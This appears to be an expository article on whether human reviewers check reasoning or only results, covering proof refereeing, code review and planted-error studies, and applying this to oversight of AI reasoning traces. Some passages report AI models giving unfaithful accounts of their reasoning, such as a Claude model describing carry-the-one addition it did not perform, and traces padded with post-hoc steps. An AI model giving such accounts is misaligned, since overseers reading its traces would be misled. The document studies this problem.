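# Whether human reviewers check reasoning or only conclusions, and what this means for AI oversight

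## Checking a conclusion and checking the reasoning behind it

In a review, someone other than the author reads a piece of work before other people rely on it. Mathematicians referee one another's proofs, scientists referee papers, and programmers read one another's code before it goes into a product. People can now also review the step-by-step reasoning that an AI model writes out on its way to an answer. Many plans for keeping AI systems under human control rely on people to read that reasoning and notice when something in it is wrong. Whether people do this, with machine reasoning or any other kind, is an empirical question, and the evidence is easy to misread without a few distinctions.

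A derivation is the chain of steps that someone offers in support of a conclusion. It can be a proof, the method and analysis of a scientific paper, the logic of a program or a written argument. In a conclusion check, the reviewer judges the work only by its result, for example by asking whether it is plausible, whether a fresh calculation agrees with it or whether the program passes its tests. In a step check, the reviewer takes one step and asks whether it follows from what came before. A reviewer who is short of time may do a spot check, which means step-checking only some of the steps.

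*Verify to Amplify* (2026), a theoretical paper on training automatic checkers, defines the step check precisely. The checker receives a problem and a sequence of steps, and answers yes if the last step is a valid inference from the problem and the earlier steps, assuming those earlier steps are correct. It therefore rejects the step that introduces a mistake but accepts later steps that follow validly from it.

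Checking the reasoning in a proof is hard work for a human reader, which gives them a reason to skip it. *How do mathematicians determine if an argument is a valid proof?* (Weber, 2008) explains that the reader has to find which earlier statements a new statement rests on, and then which general principle (the "warrant") permits the step. Proofs often leave the warrant out, so the reader must supply it and decide whether it is true. *Validations of Proofs Considered as Texts* (Selden and Selden, 2003) adds that the checking is often much longer than the proof itself, because the reader may have to construct small proofs of their own.

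### A bad step and a right answer

Crossing out both 6s in 16/64 leaves 1/4, which is correct. But the method is invalid because crossing out digits is not division. The 6 in 16 stands for six, and the 6 in 64 stands for sixty. A reviewer who only checks the result with a calculator will approve the work.

Algebra shows how lucky this is. If the top number has digits *a* and *b*, and the bottom number has digits *b* and *c*, crossing out the *b*s gives the right value only when (10*a* + *b*)/(10*b* + *c*) equals *a*/*c*, which works out to *c* = 10*ab*/(9*a* + *b*). With digits from 1 to 9, 360 fractions below one have this shape, and four of them satisfy the equation: 16/64, 19/95, 26/65 and 49/98. A teacher who set those four would get four right answers from a pupil whose rule fails on the other 356. On 13/39, for instance, the rule gives 1/9, but the answer is 1/3.

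Reasoning can be sound or faulty and answers can be right or wrong, so there are four possible cases. A pupil simplifying 16/64 who divides the top and bottom by 16 reasons soundly and gets the right answer, 1/4. One who subtracts 10 from both and gets 6/54, or 1/9, reasons badly and gets the wrong answer. One who crosses out the sixes gets 1/4 by faulty reasoning. Sound reasoning with a wrong answer usually starts from something false, as when a pupil misreads the fraction as 16/46, correctly halves both numbers and gets 8/23 without an invalid step. A reviewer who checks only the answer will accept the crossed-out sixes and reject the misreading, while one who checks only whether each step follows from the last will do the opposite.

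AI models also reach right answers through bad steps. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) gives an example from a DeepMind model. The model had to work out how many face masks a man uses in two days if he changes his mask twice each time he goes out and goes out three times a day. It correctly answered 12, but its reasoning included the statement that he "goes out 6 face masks every day".

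Knowing that a theorem is true may be no help in judging whether an attempted proof of it is valid. Selden and Selden showed students four attempts to prove that if *n*² is a multiple of 3, then *n* is too. The theorem is true and all four attempts end in a true statement, but only one is a proof. One of the others assumes that *n* is a multiple of 3 and tries to show that *n*² is, which is the converse.

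### When checking the answer is enough

A wrong answer shows that a step or a starting assumption was wrong. A right answer is weaker evidence about the steps, and it becomes weaker the more easily bad reasoning could reach the same answer. Bad reasoning will often get a yes-or-no question right by luck, but it is unlikely to produce the correct five-digit number.

Uesato and colleagues reasonably propose judging by results when a reliable and complete measure of the result exists, and judging the process otherwise. Their example is the layout of a computer chip. Engineers can measure its power consumption and area, so nobody needs to follow the reasoning that produced it.

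The rule favors checking the reasoning in two common situations. The first is when nobody can check the answer independently. For a new theorem or a long-range forecast, the derivation may be the only evidence. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, point out that without an easily checked answer, deciding whether a solution is correct amounts to finding its first mistake. They expect harder domains to usually lack such answers. The second situation is when someone will reuse the method. Crossing out the sixes in 16/64 gives the correct value, 1/4, but the same method gives the wrong value for nearly every other fraction. Programs are a common example of reuse, since people write them to run on inputs that no test has covered.

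### What a detection rate leaves out

Most studies of reviewers report a detection rate, the share of real errors that reviewers find. On its own the number means very little. It needs a false-alarm rate beside it, the share of sound items in which reviewers report an error. Suppose a reviewer reads 100 derivations, of which 20 contain a mistake, with these results:

| | Reviewer reports an error | Reviewer reports no error |
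|---|---|---|
| 20 faulty derivations | 16 | 4 |
| 80 sound derivations | 64 | 16 |

The reviewer detects 16 of the 20 faulty derivations, or 80%, but also raises false alarms on 64 of the 80 sound ones, which is also 80%. Only 16 of the reviewer's 80 complaints are therefore correct. That is one in five, the same as the share of faulty derivations in the pile, so complaining about four in every five derivations at random would do as well. If the reviewer instead wrongly flagged only 4 sound derivations and accepted the other 76, the detection rate would still be 80%, but 16 of 20 complaints would be correct and the reviewer would be worth listening to.

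A reviewer can be right that an argument is flawed without having a valid reason for saying so. Localisation means naming the step where the error lies, rather than only saying that there is one. Weber cites an experiment in which 13 mathematics undergraduates judged a flawed proof. Six of them (46%) rejected it, but only two of those six (15% of the 13) had a legitimate mathematical reason. The lower rate is the one that matters to an author who has to repair the proof.

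All these rates also depend on what counts as an error. The automatic checker in *OPV* (2025) is told to give the number of the incorrect step, or −1 if every step is correct, and to excuse a step that the solution later corrects. A scorer who counted corrected steps as errors would get different rates from the same reviews. The answer key can also be wrong. *Verifying Human-Written Reasoning References* (2026) ran human-written reference derivations through a logic checker, then examined by hand 39 steps that still did not follow from the premises. In 21 of them, the human author had reasoned badly. The other 18 came from faulty translation into formal logic or faulty labelling of the data. A scorer who used those derivations as the answer key would count a justified objection to any of the 21 bad steps as a false alarm.

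### Reasoning written by AI models

A reasoning trace, also called a chain of thought, is the intermediate text that an AI model writes before its answer. Outcome supervision trains or judges a model by its final answers, while process supervision uses the steps that lead to them. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines an outcome reward as 1 when the final answer passes a check and 0 otherwise, and a process reward as the sum of the scores for every step, where each score depends on the problem and the steps so far. Outcome rewards are easy to compute wherever an automatic check exists, but they give full marks to correct answers reached by invalid steps, such as reducing 16/64 to 1/4 by crossing out the sixes.

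Uesato and colleagues compared the approaches on grade-school word problems. A model trained on final answers and a model trained to imitate worked solutions got nearly the same share of problems wrong, 23.5% and 22.3%. But 19.8% of the first model's correct answers contained a bad step, compared with 11.4% of the second's. The size of that gap is uncertain because the human raters often disagreed about which steps were bad. Lightman and colleagues then found that process supervision could also improve the answers. They trained two graders and used them to pick the best of 100 attempts at questions from recent science and mathematics exams. The grader trained on step labels picked a correct answer 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for the one trained on final answers.

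People supplied those 800,000 step labels, which cover 75,000 solutions, so this kind of process supervision is only as good as people's checks of the steps. People sometimes have help with those checks. Uesato and colleagues' annotators had a correct reference solution while they looked for the first major mistake, but an overseer reading a trace on a problem that nobody has solved will not have one.

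A reviewer can ask whether the steps in a trace are valid, and also whether the trace shows what produced the answer. The second property is called faithfulness, and it has no close counterpart in refereeing a proof. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, define it as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning process. They distinguish it from plausibility, which is how convincing people find the explanation, and call it dangerous to confuse the two.

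A reasoning trace can be valid or faithful without being both. A model simplifying 16/64 might retrieve 1/4 from memory and then write that it divided both numbers by 16, which makes the trace valid but unfaithful. If the model instead cancels the sixes internally and the trace records this, the trace is faithful but invalid. In an earlier version of *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues included correct procedure in their definition of faithfulness. The current version (2026) no longer strictly requires sound steps, because a model can itself reason badly.

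They also describe a real case of valid but unfaithful reasoning. Researchers traced the internal workings of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku as it added 36 and 59. Part of the computation used something like a lookup table for sums of roughly that size. When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it described adding digit by digit and carrying the one. Every step of that explanation is correct arithmetic, so a reviewer checking each step would pass it.

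Reading can sometimes expose an unfaithful trace. Barez and colleagues describe a model that calculates the long side of a triangle as 16, then uses the correct value, 13, a few lines later and gets the perimeter right. A careful reader can see that the answer cannot have come from the steps as written. An unfaithful trace without such an error is harder to detect. *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* (2026) points out that a fully consistent chain looks the same whether the model reasoned through it or wrote it after reaching the answer.

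Some of what an auditor reads may have no bearing on the answer. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) tracked how strongly models favoured their eventual answer as they wrote. In 314 traces with steps written after the model had settled on an answer, those steps made up 31% of the trace on average, and the answer never changed during them. These traces were chosen because they contained such steps, so the figure does not show how common the pattern is. But a reviewer could check nearly a third of such a trace step by step and learn nothing about where the answer came from.

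### Ability and habit

Being able to find errors when told to look for them is different from habitually checking for them without being told. An oversight plan usually depends on habit, because a reviewer who reads hundreds of traces a month gets no warning about which one contains a mistake. Many experiments measure something closer to ability.

The gap can be very large. In *Less is More*, Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022) gave 150 people, most of them working software engineers, a 160-line code change to review. It contained two security flaws: it wrote users' passwords to an error log, and it used MD5, a method of scrambling passwords that attackers broke long ago. Of the 33 reviewers given no special instruction, one (3%) found the logging flaw and seven (21%) found the MD5 flaw. Of the 41 asked to focus on security, 46% found the logging flaw and 61% found the MD5 flaw. Adding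 a security checklist made no significant difference. One uninstructed reviewer explained the miss: "I was optimizing for code structure/readability/architecture instead of security."

Everyone in that experiment read the same flawed code, so the results can't show how often reviewers raise false alarms. Reviewers did have to comment on the actual flaw to get credit, so general suspicion would not have counted. A more serious limitation is that the instruction named the kind of flaw to look for, while a person auditing an AI model's reasoning will often not know what kind of mistake to expect.

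The eight students whom Selden and Selden interviewed about the multiples of 3 had no such hint, and they improved too. At first reading they rejected the three flawed arguments in 10 of 24 judgments. By the end of the interview they did so in 18 of 24, although the interviewer only kept asking what they thought and never told them which arguments were proofs. None of them rejected the valid proof at either point, so they had not simply become more suspicious. Eight students is a small sample, and part of the gain came from not allowing them to answer "unsure" at the end, but most of them could do better than their first reading suggested.

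Some reviewers miss an error even after they are told it exists. *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?* (2021) reports an experiment in which 146 reviewers each read code with one planted vulnerability. Those who missed it were warned that it existed and looked again. For 80 reviewers, the flaw was SQL injection, a well-known weakness that lets an attacker enter database commands through an input field. Of these, 52 found it at first, and 13 of the other 28 found it after the warning. The other 66 reviewers read code with a less familiar failure to check user input. Only 14 found it at first, and 7 of the remaining 52 found it after the warning. Habit accounts for a good part of the misses on SQL injection, but 45 of the 66 reviewers given the less familiar flaw could not find it even when they knew it was there.

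## What reviewers say they check and what eye-tracking shows

Mathematicians are a good group to start with in studying whether reviewers check reasoning, because a reader can in principle check a proof without repeating an experiment or asking anyone for data. Researchers have interviewed mathematicians, surveyed them and recorded their eye movements, and the recordings don't always match what the mathematicians say.

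### What mathematicians say about published proofs

Weber and Mejia-Ramos, in *Why and how mathematicians read proofs*, interviewed nine tenured mathematicians at a large American research university about why they read their colleagues' published proofs. All nine said they read for ideas they could use in their own work. Six said they sometimes also wanted to know whether a proof was correct, although some may have been thinking of refereeing. Two said they did not check published proofs. One of them said of correctness, "If it's in a journal, I assume it is." By contrast, one mathematician felt "psychologically disabled" from using a theorem without following its proof, even if a respected colleague believed it.

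Weber and Mejia-Ramos drew on these interviews, Weber's eight earlier ones and the writings of mathematicians and philosophers to identify three ways of reading a proof. A reader can appeal to authority, accepting the proof because competent people have already examined it, or go line by line, checking every step. The third way is modular: the reader groups long stretches of argument into a few methods and asks whether those methods would prove the theorem. One of the nine interviewees described something close to modular reading. He asks whether the theorem is likely to be true and what the author would have to show, then finds the main idea and sees whether it works. If it does, he expects the details to work too. He does not always follow every step, "even when I referee."

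One reason to read this way is that line-by-line reading of a long proof leaves a careful reader with a lot of doubt, even when no single step looks bad. If mistakes in different steps are independent, the reader's confidence that the whole proof is valid should be the product of their confidence in each step. With 99% confidence in each step, that comes to 82% for a proof of 20 steps and only 37% for a proof of 100.

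Weber and Mejia-Ramos suggest that readers deal with the doubt by returning to the weakest steps. A thorough reader constructs a small proof of the doubtful step, but some mathematicians only try an example. One of Weber's participants was unsure about an assertion, found that it held for a single example, and then accepted the entire proof. All nine of the later interviewees said that examples increased their confidence in a proof. Trying an example is a conclusion check on one line. It can expose a false statement, but it cannot show that a true statement follows from the lines above it.

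Modular readers may still be good at judging theorems. Weber and Mejia-Ramos cite estimates that half of published proofs contain logical errors while most published theorems are true, which makes sense if mathematicians judge methods better than details. The 50% figure is shaky, though, because a well-known source for it is a remark that a former editor of *Mathematical Reviews* made "somewhat in jest" (quoted in Greiffenhagen, 2024, *Checking correctness in mathematical peer review*).

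To see how common these attitudes are, Mejia-Ramos and Weber (2014), in a follow-up also titled *Why and how mathematicians read proofs*, surveyed 118 mathematicians in leading American departments. Weber, Inglis and Mejia-Ramos, in *How mathematicians obtain conviction*, report the answers on trust, including those of 54 mathematicians with experience of refereeing:

| Statement, paraphrased | Agree | Disagree |
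|---|---|---|
| I often enough believe a proof is correct because a journal published it | 72% | 12% |
| A respected journal's quality often enough raises my confidence in a proof | 67% | 17% |
| I am often enough very confident in a published proof because I trust its author | 83% | 7% |
| I am often enough very confident in a proof I am refereeing because I trust its author | 39% | 41% |

The original wording in each case was "it is not uncommon for me", or close to it, so someone who takes one proof in five on trust could honestly say yes. The answers therefore show that trust in journals is widespread, but not how much of a mathematician's reading it replaces.

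The sample matters too. Dreher and Heinze (2018), in *Mathematicians' Criteria for Accepting Theorems and Proofs*, point out that only 28% of the 118 were faculty members and more than half had never refereed a paper. Their own survey covered 243 mathematicians who had attended workshops at Oberwolfach, a prestigious research institute in Germany. At least 114 were full professors. The professors were less willing than the postdocs to accept a theorem because a journal had published it or many other mathematicians had checked it. People who had never refereed a paper trusted journals much more than experienced referees did, but that group had only seven people.

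Dreher and Heinze's respondents agreed most strongly that they accept a theorem if they have verified its proof step by step. Nearly anyone would agree with that, including someone who never verifies anything, so the answers about weaker evidence are more informative. A minority rejected every criterion except their own step-by-step check. The others gave some weight to both partial checks and other people's judgment. They split about evenly between those who trusted their own partial checks more than journals and those who trusted journals more.

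Some experimental evidence supports what mathematicians say about authors. Weber and colleagues describe a study in which Inglis and Mejia-Ramos asked 190 research mathematicians to rate the persuasiveness of an argument from 0 to 100. The half who were told that it came from a textbook by J. E. Littlewood, a well-known mathematician, rated it more than 17 points higher than the half who saw no name. A later study replicated the result. However, this argument was not a proof, and when the mathematicians read actual proofs, the name had no effect, possibly because the proofs were simple enough for readers to judge on their own.

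### What referees and editors say

Referees usually read a proof before any journal has vouched for it, so they can't substitute trust in the journal for checking, but they can still trust the author, because referees in mathematics normally know who wrote the paper. In the survey, 39% of the mathematicians with refereeing experience admitted to relying on this, far below the 83% for published proofs. Mejia-Ramos and Weber conclude that refereeing a proof and reading a published one are substantially different activities. *Watching Mathematicians Read Mathematics* (Inglis and Alcock, 2018) reports that large majorities also said they check validity when they referee.

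Nathanson, a mathematician, gave a much bleaker account in an opinion piece for the *Notices of the American Mathematical Society*. "Many (I think most) papers in most refereed journals are not refereed," he wrote. In his description, the supposed referee reads the introduction and the results, glances at the proofs and recommends publication if everything seems all right. Geist, Löwe and Van Kerkhove (2010), in *Peer review and knowledge by testimony in mathematics*, quote the passage at length. Nathanson's evidence is that he often finds mistakes in journal articles. But a mistake can be published whether the referee never read the line or read it carefully and missed the problem.

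Mathematicians do not agree on what a referee is for. Geist and colleagues explain that a journal typically sends a paper to one referee with few instructions beyond a deadline. Some mathematicians think the referee's main job is to check the proofs, while others hold the author responsible for correctness and ask only that the referee be reasonably convinced. Because referees are anonymous, readers of the published article can't tell which approach the referee took. Geist and colleagues also asked 13 journal editors about the referee's role. According to Greiffenhagen's summary, only half expected referees to check all the details of a proof, and about half thought that referees did these checks well.

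In an interview that Geist and colleagues reproduce, a mathematician describes how a referee can notice a doubtful step and still let it pass. In the example, the paper is 50 pages long and its author is famous. The argument seems plausible, but the referee isn't sure it is true and wonders whether he just doesn't know enough. He is also short of time. He tends to rely on the author's reputation and believe the paper, telling himself that the author is the one publishing it.

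Andersen interviewed seven mathematicians about refereeing. Greiffenhagen reports that they typically compared the results with what they already knew and looked closely at those that seemed surprising or suspicious, rather than checking every detail. So they used the conclusions to decide what to spot-check. This uses a referee's time efficiently, but it gives the least protection against a bad step that leads to an expected result. Andersen still defends the common practice of using a single referee, arguing that one is enough to assess validity because of how mathematicians work.

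The largest study of the process is Greiffenhagen's own. He conducted 95 interviews, 87 with journal editors and eight with publishers' staff, and collected more than 100 referee reports and related letters. The editors mostly discussed highly ranked journals. They described the same kind of selective reading. Referees seldom go through a paper line by line, but they often know which "key places" need detailed checking, and they look closely at other passages that seem suspicious. An author's reputation also affects how they read. That reputation covers only certain areas, and it suffers if the author keeps publishing sloppy papers.

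Editors do not watch referees read, so their accounts of how referees work are second-hand. A referee's report is better evidence when it questions a particular step, because that shows someone examined the step closely. A short report recommending acceptance shows very little, since a referee could write the same half page after an afternoon's work or a month's.

Greiffenhagen found that referees rarely spot a straightforward mistake. More often they reach a passage they cannot follow and ask the author to fill the gap. The author usually can, but occasionally withdraws the paper after trying. Much of the checking in mathematics therefore consists of asking the author questions, which works only if referees are willing to admit they are lost, and the referee of the 50-page paper was not. Most of the editors accept that some mistakes will get through, but expect other mathematicians to eventually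 find those in important papers. They value peer review because, in one person's words, it "adds a bit of certainty".

### Where mathematicians look

Eye-tracking lets researchers measure where readers look instead of relying on what readers report. When people read, their eyes make brief stops, called fixations, and then jump to another place in movements called saccades. A fixation usually lasts between 150 and 500 milliseconds. Readers take in information only during fixations, so a camera that records them gives a good indication of where a reader's attention went. It is an imperfect measure because people can look at one thing and think about another.

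In *Expert and Novice Approaches to Reading Mathematical Proofs*, Inglis and Alcock used this method in 2012 with 12 research mathematicians and 18 first-year undergraduates. Each person read six short arguments on a screen and decided whether each was a valid proof. Four of the arguments were the attempted proofs about multiples of 3 that Selden and Selden had given to their students. Participants had no time limit, and the experimenter left the room after a practice proof.

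The two groups did not differ significantly in total reading time, but they spent it differently:

| Measure | Mathematicians | Undergraduates |
|---|---|---|
| Share of looking time spent on formulas | 45% | 55% |
| Total time spent on formulas | 349 seconds | 370 seconds |
| Average fixation on formulas | 343 milliseconds | 433 milliseconds |
| Jumps between lines, per proof | 78.8 | 53.3 |
| Share of reading time before first looking at the last line | 50% | 66% |

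The groups spent about the same time on formulas, but the mathematicians spent longer on the words, where authors usually say how one statement depends on another. The mathematicians also jumped between lines almost 50% more often, mostly between neighboring lines, as we would expect from someone working out why a line follows from the one before it.

Inglis and Alcock tested that interpretation on a nine-line argument with one false statement. The false statement, on the fifth line, was that every number which leaves remainder 1 when divided by 4 has a prime divisor that also leaves remainder 1. The number 9 is a counterexample, since its only prime divisor is 3. The rest of the logic is sound. All the mathematicians rejected the argument, but only 55% of the undergraduates did.

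The researchers then sorted the eight transitions between consecutive lines by whether the reader needed to supply a warrant, the unstated principle that permits a step. They counted how often each reader looked from a line to the previous one and back again. The mathematicians made 14.9 more of these movements where a warrant was needed than where it was not, and the undergraduates made 5.0 more. This fits the idea that mathematicians put more effort into finding warrants. But mathematicians who simply looked back more often everywhere would also have produced a larger difference, because six of the eight transitions needed a warrant and the figures appear to be totals.

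Even so, these mathematicians judged the arguments by more than their conclusions. They read through the lines, kept going back to connect them, and reliably rejected the three arguments that contained clear mistakes.

They agreed much less about the other three. Five of the 12 rejected the argument that Selden and Selden regard as the one genuine proof in their set. The mathematicians split six to six on another argument, about logarithms. Some objections concerned style, but others were mathematical. One mathematician could not tell which definitions of the exponential and the logarithm the author was assuming, and said of the argument, "I bet it works". She apparently believed that it could be justified, but doubted that the author had done so. Someone scoring her answer against a key would have to decide whether an unstated definition counts as an error.

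### The dispute over skimming

The recordings contradict mathematicians' own accounts on one point, whether they skim a proof before reading it closely. Several mathematicians Weber interviewed said they first go through a proof quickly to get the overall structure, then return for the details. In the later survey, 92% agreed that it was not uncommon for them to skim a proof in a respected journal before reading it line by line.

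A reader who skims a proof before reading it line by line should reach the last line early. In the 2012 recordings, the mathematicians first looked at the last line, on average, halfway through their reading time. That suggests a slow first reading followed by a good deal of rereading. The pattern was the same for a proof by contradiction with two separate cases, where an early look at the structure should have been useful. One mathematician told the experimenters afterwards that she would typically scan a proof before reading it line by line, but her eye movements did not match this description.

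Weber and Mejia-Ramos objected in 2013 that averages hide variation. Someone who skims three proofs and reads three slowly will look, on average, like a steady reader. They calculated an "initial reading ratio" for each person on each proof, the share of the reading time that passed before the person first looked at the last line. They concluded that half of the mathematicians had finished a first read-through of the logarithm argument within 30% of their reading time.

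*Skimming*, Inglis and Alcock's reply, shows how this measure can mislead. One mathematician had a ratio of 0.006 because their eyes landed once on the last line almost immediately. They then read the lines roughly in order and did not look at the last line again until 51% of the time had passed. A blink or head movement can cause a stray fixation like this. An early first look at the last line therefore may not indicate skimming, though a late one is good evidence that the reader did not skim.

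When Inglis and Alcock plotted every fixation on the logarithm argument for all 12 mathematicians, the fastest genuine first read-through took around 30% of that reader's time. Stray fixations can only make a first look seem earlier than it was, so their averages would, if anything, exaggerate skimming. Inglis and Alcock have the stronger case on this point. But they accepted that their proofs were much shorter than those in research papers, and there may be little point in skimming a proof that fits on one screen.

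In a 2018 study, Inglis and Alcock addressed that problem by asking ten mathematicians each to choose a research paper they already planned to read. The papers ran from 4 to 53 pages, and reading times from 17 to 65 minutes. The researchers fitted a smooth curve to each person's path through the paper so that a stray fixation would not count. They defined a skim as reaching the last third of the paper within the first third of the reading time, and nobody skimmed by this definition. Five people read more or less straight through, and three did so and then reread particular sections. Of the other two, one got stuck after failing to understand the introduction, and one spent much of the session making notes. The researchers examined the first self-contained argument in each paper and found no skimming there either.

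If 92% of mathematicians skimmed every time they read, the chance of finding no skimmers among ten would be 0.08¹⁰, or about one in 90 billion. Inglis and Alcock report a figure of this size, but it overstates the evidence because the 92% had only said that skimming was "not uncommon" for them. If mathematicians skim half the time, the chance of seeing no skimming in ten sessions is about one in 1,000. If they skim a quarter of the time, the chance is nearly 6%. The study makes it unlikely that mathematicians normally begin a paper by skimming it, but they may do so occasionally.

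Inglis and Alcock also suggest that they and the people surveyed may have meant different things by "skim". Perhaps mathematicians would call the whole recorded session, up to an hour of reading, a skim. In that case the survey answers could be accurate, and mathematicians would read a paper line by line only later, or rarely. That would be more worrying for anyone who relies on them to check proofs.

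### Why accounts and recordings differ

Skimming concerns the order in which people read, not whether they check anything. The dispute still matters because it suggests that experts can be wrong about how they read. If a mathematician can be sincerely mistaken about something as simple as whether she looked ahead, her report that she checks the important steps also needs independent evidence.

Mathematicians' admissions that they trust published proofs are probably more reliable than their claims to check carefully. Dreher and Heinze warn that people may answer surveys in ways that make them look good. In a profession that prizes proof, this should lead mathematicians to exaggerate how much they check. It is unlikely to explain why 72% of them say they sometimes believe a proof because a journal printed it.

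The interviews and the recordings may not really conflict on whether mathematicians check steps. The interviews were about published work by professionals, often people the reader knew of. In the 2012 experiment, mathematicians were told that four of the arguments were student work and two were submissions to a popular mathematics journal, and were explicitly asked whether each was valid. One mathematician told Weber that he would assume the steps in a trusted colleague's proof were correct and work hard to justify them, but that he was less inclined to work through anything odd in a student's proof. So the experiment removed the main reason mathematicians give for not checking. It measured what they can do when asked, much as the code reviewers in the previous section found more security flaws when told to look for them.

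Being observed may also have made the readers more careful. The experimenter left the room, but the readers knew that a machine was recording them and that researchers would see their verdicts. They also had a quiet room, no deadline and arguments that fit on a screen. A busy referee with a 50-page manuscript lacks these advantages, and none of the experiments recorded a referee reviewing a real submission.

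More fundamentally, the recordings show where people looked but not whether they checked what they read. The undergraduates spent about as long on the arguments as the mathematicians did, with longer fixations on the formulas, yet 45% of them accepted the argument with the false fifth line. We can't tell from their eye movements whether they never questioned that line or questioned it but failed to think of the number 9. Inglis and Alcock acknowledge that a fixation does not indicate why someone is looking at text or whether they have processed it successfully.

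Eye movements may not show whether a reader is trying to check a proof. When experts and novices read one proof to understand it and another to judge its validity, their reading behavior was almost the same in both tasks. This may be because understanding a proof involves checking it, or because people who are asked to check a proof mostly just try to understand it. The recordings can't distinguish these explanations, because the eyes go back and forth between the same lines in either case. To find out whether a reader has checked a step, an experimenter needs to know that the step is wrong and see whether the reader objects.

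### People who review code

Programmers also rely on authors' reputations. When they review a colleague's pull request, which is a proposed change to a shared code base, they can consider the colleague's record, familiarity with that part of the program and readiness to answer questions. When an AI system has written the code, these signals are missing or harder to interpret.

*Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 239 software practitioners in 31 countries, asking each of them matching questions about how they review changes by people and by AI. Almost two-thirds (64.9%) said they started with less trust in AI-written changes, and 61.1% said they required more evidence before approving them. For these changes, respondents put less weight on the author's track record and more on the expertise of the person who had prompted the AI and on whether the change was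 limited in size.

The respondents also differed on what evidence would be enough:

| Response | AI-written changes | Human-written changes |
|---|---|---|
| My own reasoning through critical cases is sufficient evidence | 55.2% | 28.5% |
| I would block approval if some uncertainty remained | 43.9% | 19.4% |
| Unclear ownership is a reason to pause the review | 29.3% | 14.6% |

The first row is the most relevant to whether reviewers check reasoning. Relying on tests is a conclusion check, while reasoning through critical cases is closer to a spot check, because the reviewer follows the program's logic, at least for the inputs most likely to cause trouble. For AI-written changes, respondents less often treated test coverage as sufficient evidence, and more often said that they would rewrite part of any complicated logic themselves to verify it. By their own account, they shift from checking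 results toward checking reasoning when AI wrote the code.

The 55.2% is the share who named their own reasoning as sufficient evidence, not the share of AI-written changes that receive such a review or of reviewers who carry one out. Asking the same person about human and AI authors also makes the comparison obvious, and most programmers know which answer sounds responsible. Logs of actual reviews are a better guide to what people do at work.

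Experiments on what reviewers do when they believe a machine wrote the code give mixed results. Rahman and colleagues summarize three, including these two. Huang and colleagues used eye-tracking and brain imaging with 37 students who reviewed pull requests labeled as the work of a man, a woman or a machine. The students accepted fewer of the machine-labeled ones, but the effect was small, and the supposed machine author was an older kind of automatic repair tool. Tang and colleagues gave 28 students AI-written code to validate and repair. Telling them where the code came from changed how they inspected it, increased some kinds of checking and improved their performance.

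The third experiment, by Singh and colleagues, was much larger and measured the decision itself. They asked 385 developers whether to accept a proposed revision to some code, and varied whether the label named a human or an AI as its author. They found no statistically supported effect of the label. This suggests that programmers who say they hold AI-written code to a higher standard may not always reject more of it. It does not refute the survey, because judging one revision in an experiment is different from approving a pull request that a team will have to maintain. The complexity of the code had a clearer effect. The developers accepted more of the incorrect revisions when the code was more complex.

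## Experiments with planted errors

In a planted-error experiment, researchers insert mistakes at known places in a paper or program and send it out for review. Because they know how many mistakes they planted, they can calculate the detection rate. Ordinary review records do not allow this because the total number of errors is unknown. If a journal's referees report 30 errors in a year, the papers may have contained 35 or 300.

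The best-known experiments, run at medical journals, used no sound papers for comparison, so their results do not include a false-alarm rate.

### Flawed papers at medical journals

Godlee, Gale and Martyn, in the Peer Review Congress's *1997 Abstracts*, describe an experiment that they published in full the following year. With the authors' permission, they took a paper that the *BMJ* had accepted, introduced eight weaknesses and sent it to 420 of the journal's reviewers, 221 of whom returned a report. The median reviewer commented on two of the weaknesses, and nobody commented on more than five. Smith (1997), then the journal's editor, adds in his editorial *Peer review* that 16% of the reviewers found none.

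Godlee and her colleagues mainly wanted to know whether anonymity affects reviewing, so they hid the authors' names from some reviewers and asked some to sign their reports. Neither made a significant difference to the number of weaknesses found, although mathematicians say that an author's name affects how much they trust a proof. One group received the paper as an ordinary review request, without knowing that it was part of a study, and did about as well as the others. This suggests that the low counts did not come from reviewers making less effort for an experiment.

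Baxt, Waeckerle and colleagues (1998), in *Who reviews the reviewers?*, invented a paper reporting a trial of the drug propranolol for migraine. They planted 10 major and 13 minor errors in it and sent it to the reviewers of *Annals of Emergency Medicine*. The 203 who replied found about a third of the major errors, and 68% gave no sign of noticing that the paper's results did not support its conclusions. Readers can spot that error by comparing two parts of the paper, whereas many methodological errors are hard to spot without training in statistics. Of the planted errors, it is also the closest to a bad step in an argument.

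Schroter, Black and colleagues ran the largest of these experiments, another *BMJ* trial, to test whether training helps reviewers (*Effects of training on quality of peer review*, 2004). They approached 1,256 of the journal's reviewers, and 609 agreed to take part. The researchers took three published reports of randomized trials, removed the authors' names, and planted nine major and five minor errors in each. All three reports were about ways of organizing medical care, so that reviewers from any specialty could follow them. Everyone reviewed the first paper. One group then attended a full-day workshop, another received a self-teaching package by post, and a control group got no training. Reviewers received the second paper two to three months later and the third about six months after that.

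A later analysis of 607 of the reviewers, in the *Journal of the Royal Society of Medicine*, found that they caught an average of 2.58 of the nine major errors in the first paper (29%), 2.71 in the second (30%) and 3.0 in the third (33%). The slight rise may partly reflect who stayed in the trial, since people who dropped out after the first paper had found fewer errors in it (2.11) than those who continued (2.67). Between 418 and 522 people reviewed each paper, according to *Keep calm and carry on*, an article on the failings of academic publishing.

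The reviewers most often caught biased randomization, a flaw in how the trial assigned participants to groups. Over 60% of those who recommended rejecting a paper mentioned it. They were particularly poor at noticing errors in how a study related to its wider context. Reviewers may carry a mental list of standard faults, with randomization near the top for anyone trained in clinical trials. Checking a paper against that list would be a kind of spot check, and would miss faults that are not on it.

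Training helped a little:

| | Control | Self-taught | Workshop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major errors found in the second paper (of 9) | 2.13 | 3.14 | 2.96 |
| Major errors found in the third paper (of 9) | 2.71 | 3.37 | 3.18 |
| Recommended rejecting the second paper | 76% | 92% | 84% |

The self-taught group found one more error than the control group in the second paper, but still missed nearly six of the nine. The differences were smaller in the third paper, and were no longer significant once Schroter and colleagues adjusted for how reviewers had done at the start. A later review of ten studies by Cochrane, an organization that pools medical evidence, concluded that training peer reviewers may slightly improve their ability to detect errors.

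### Did the reviewers stop early?

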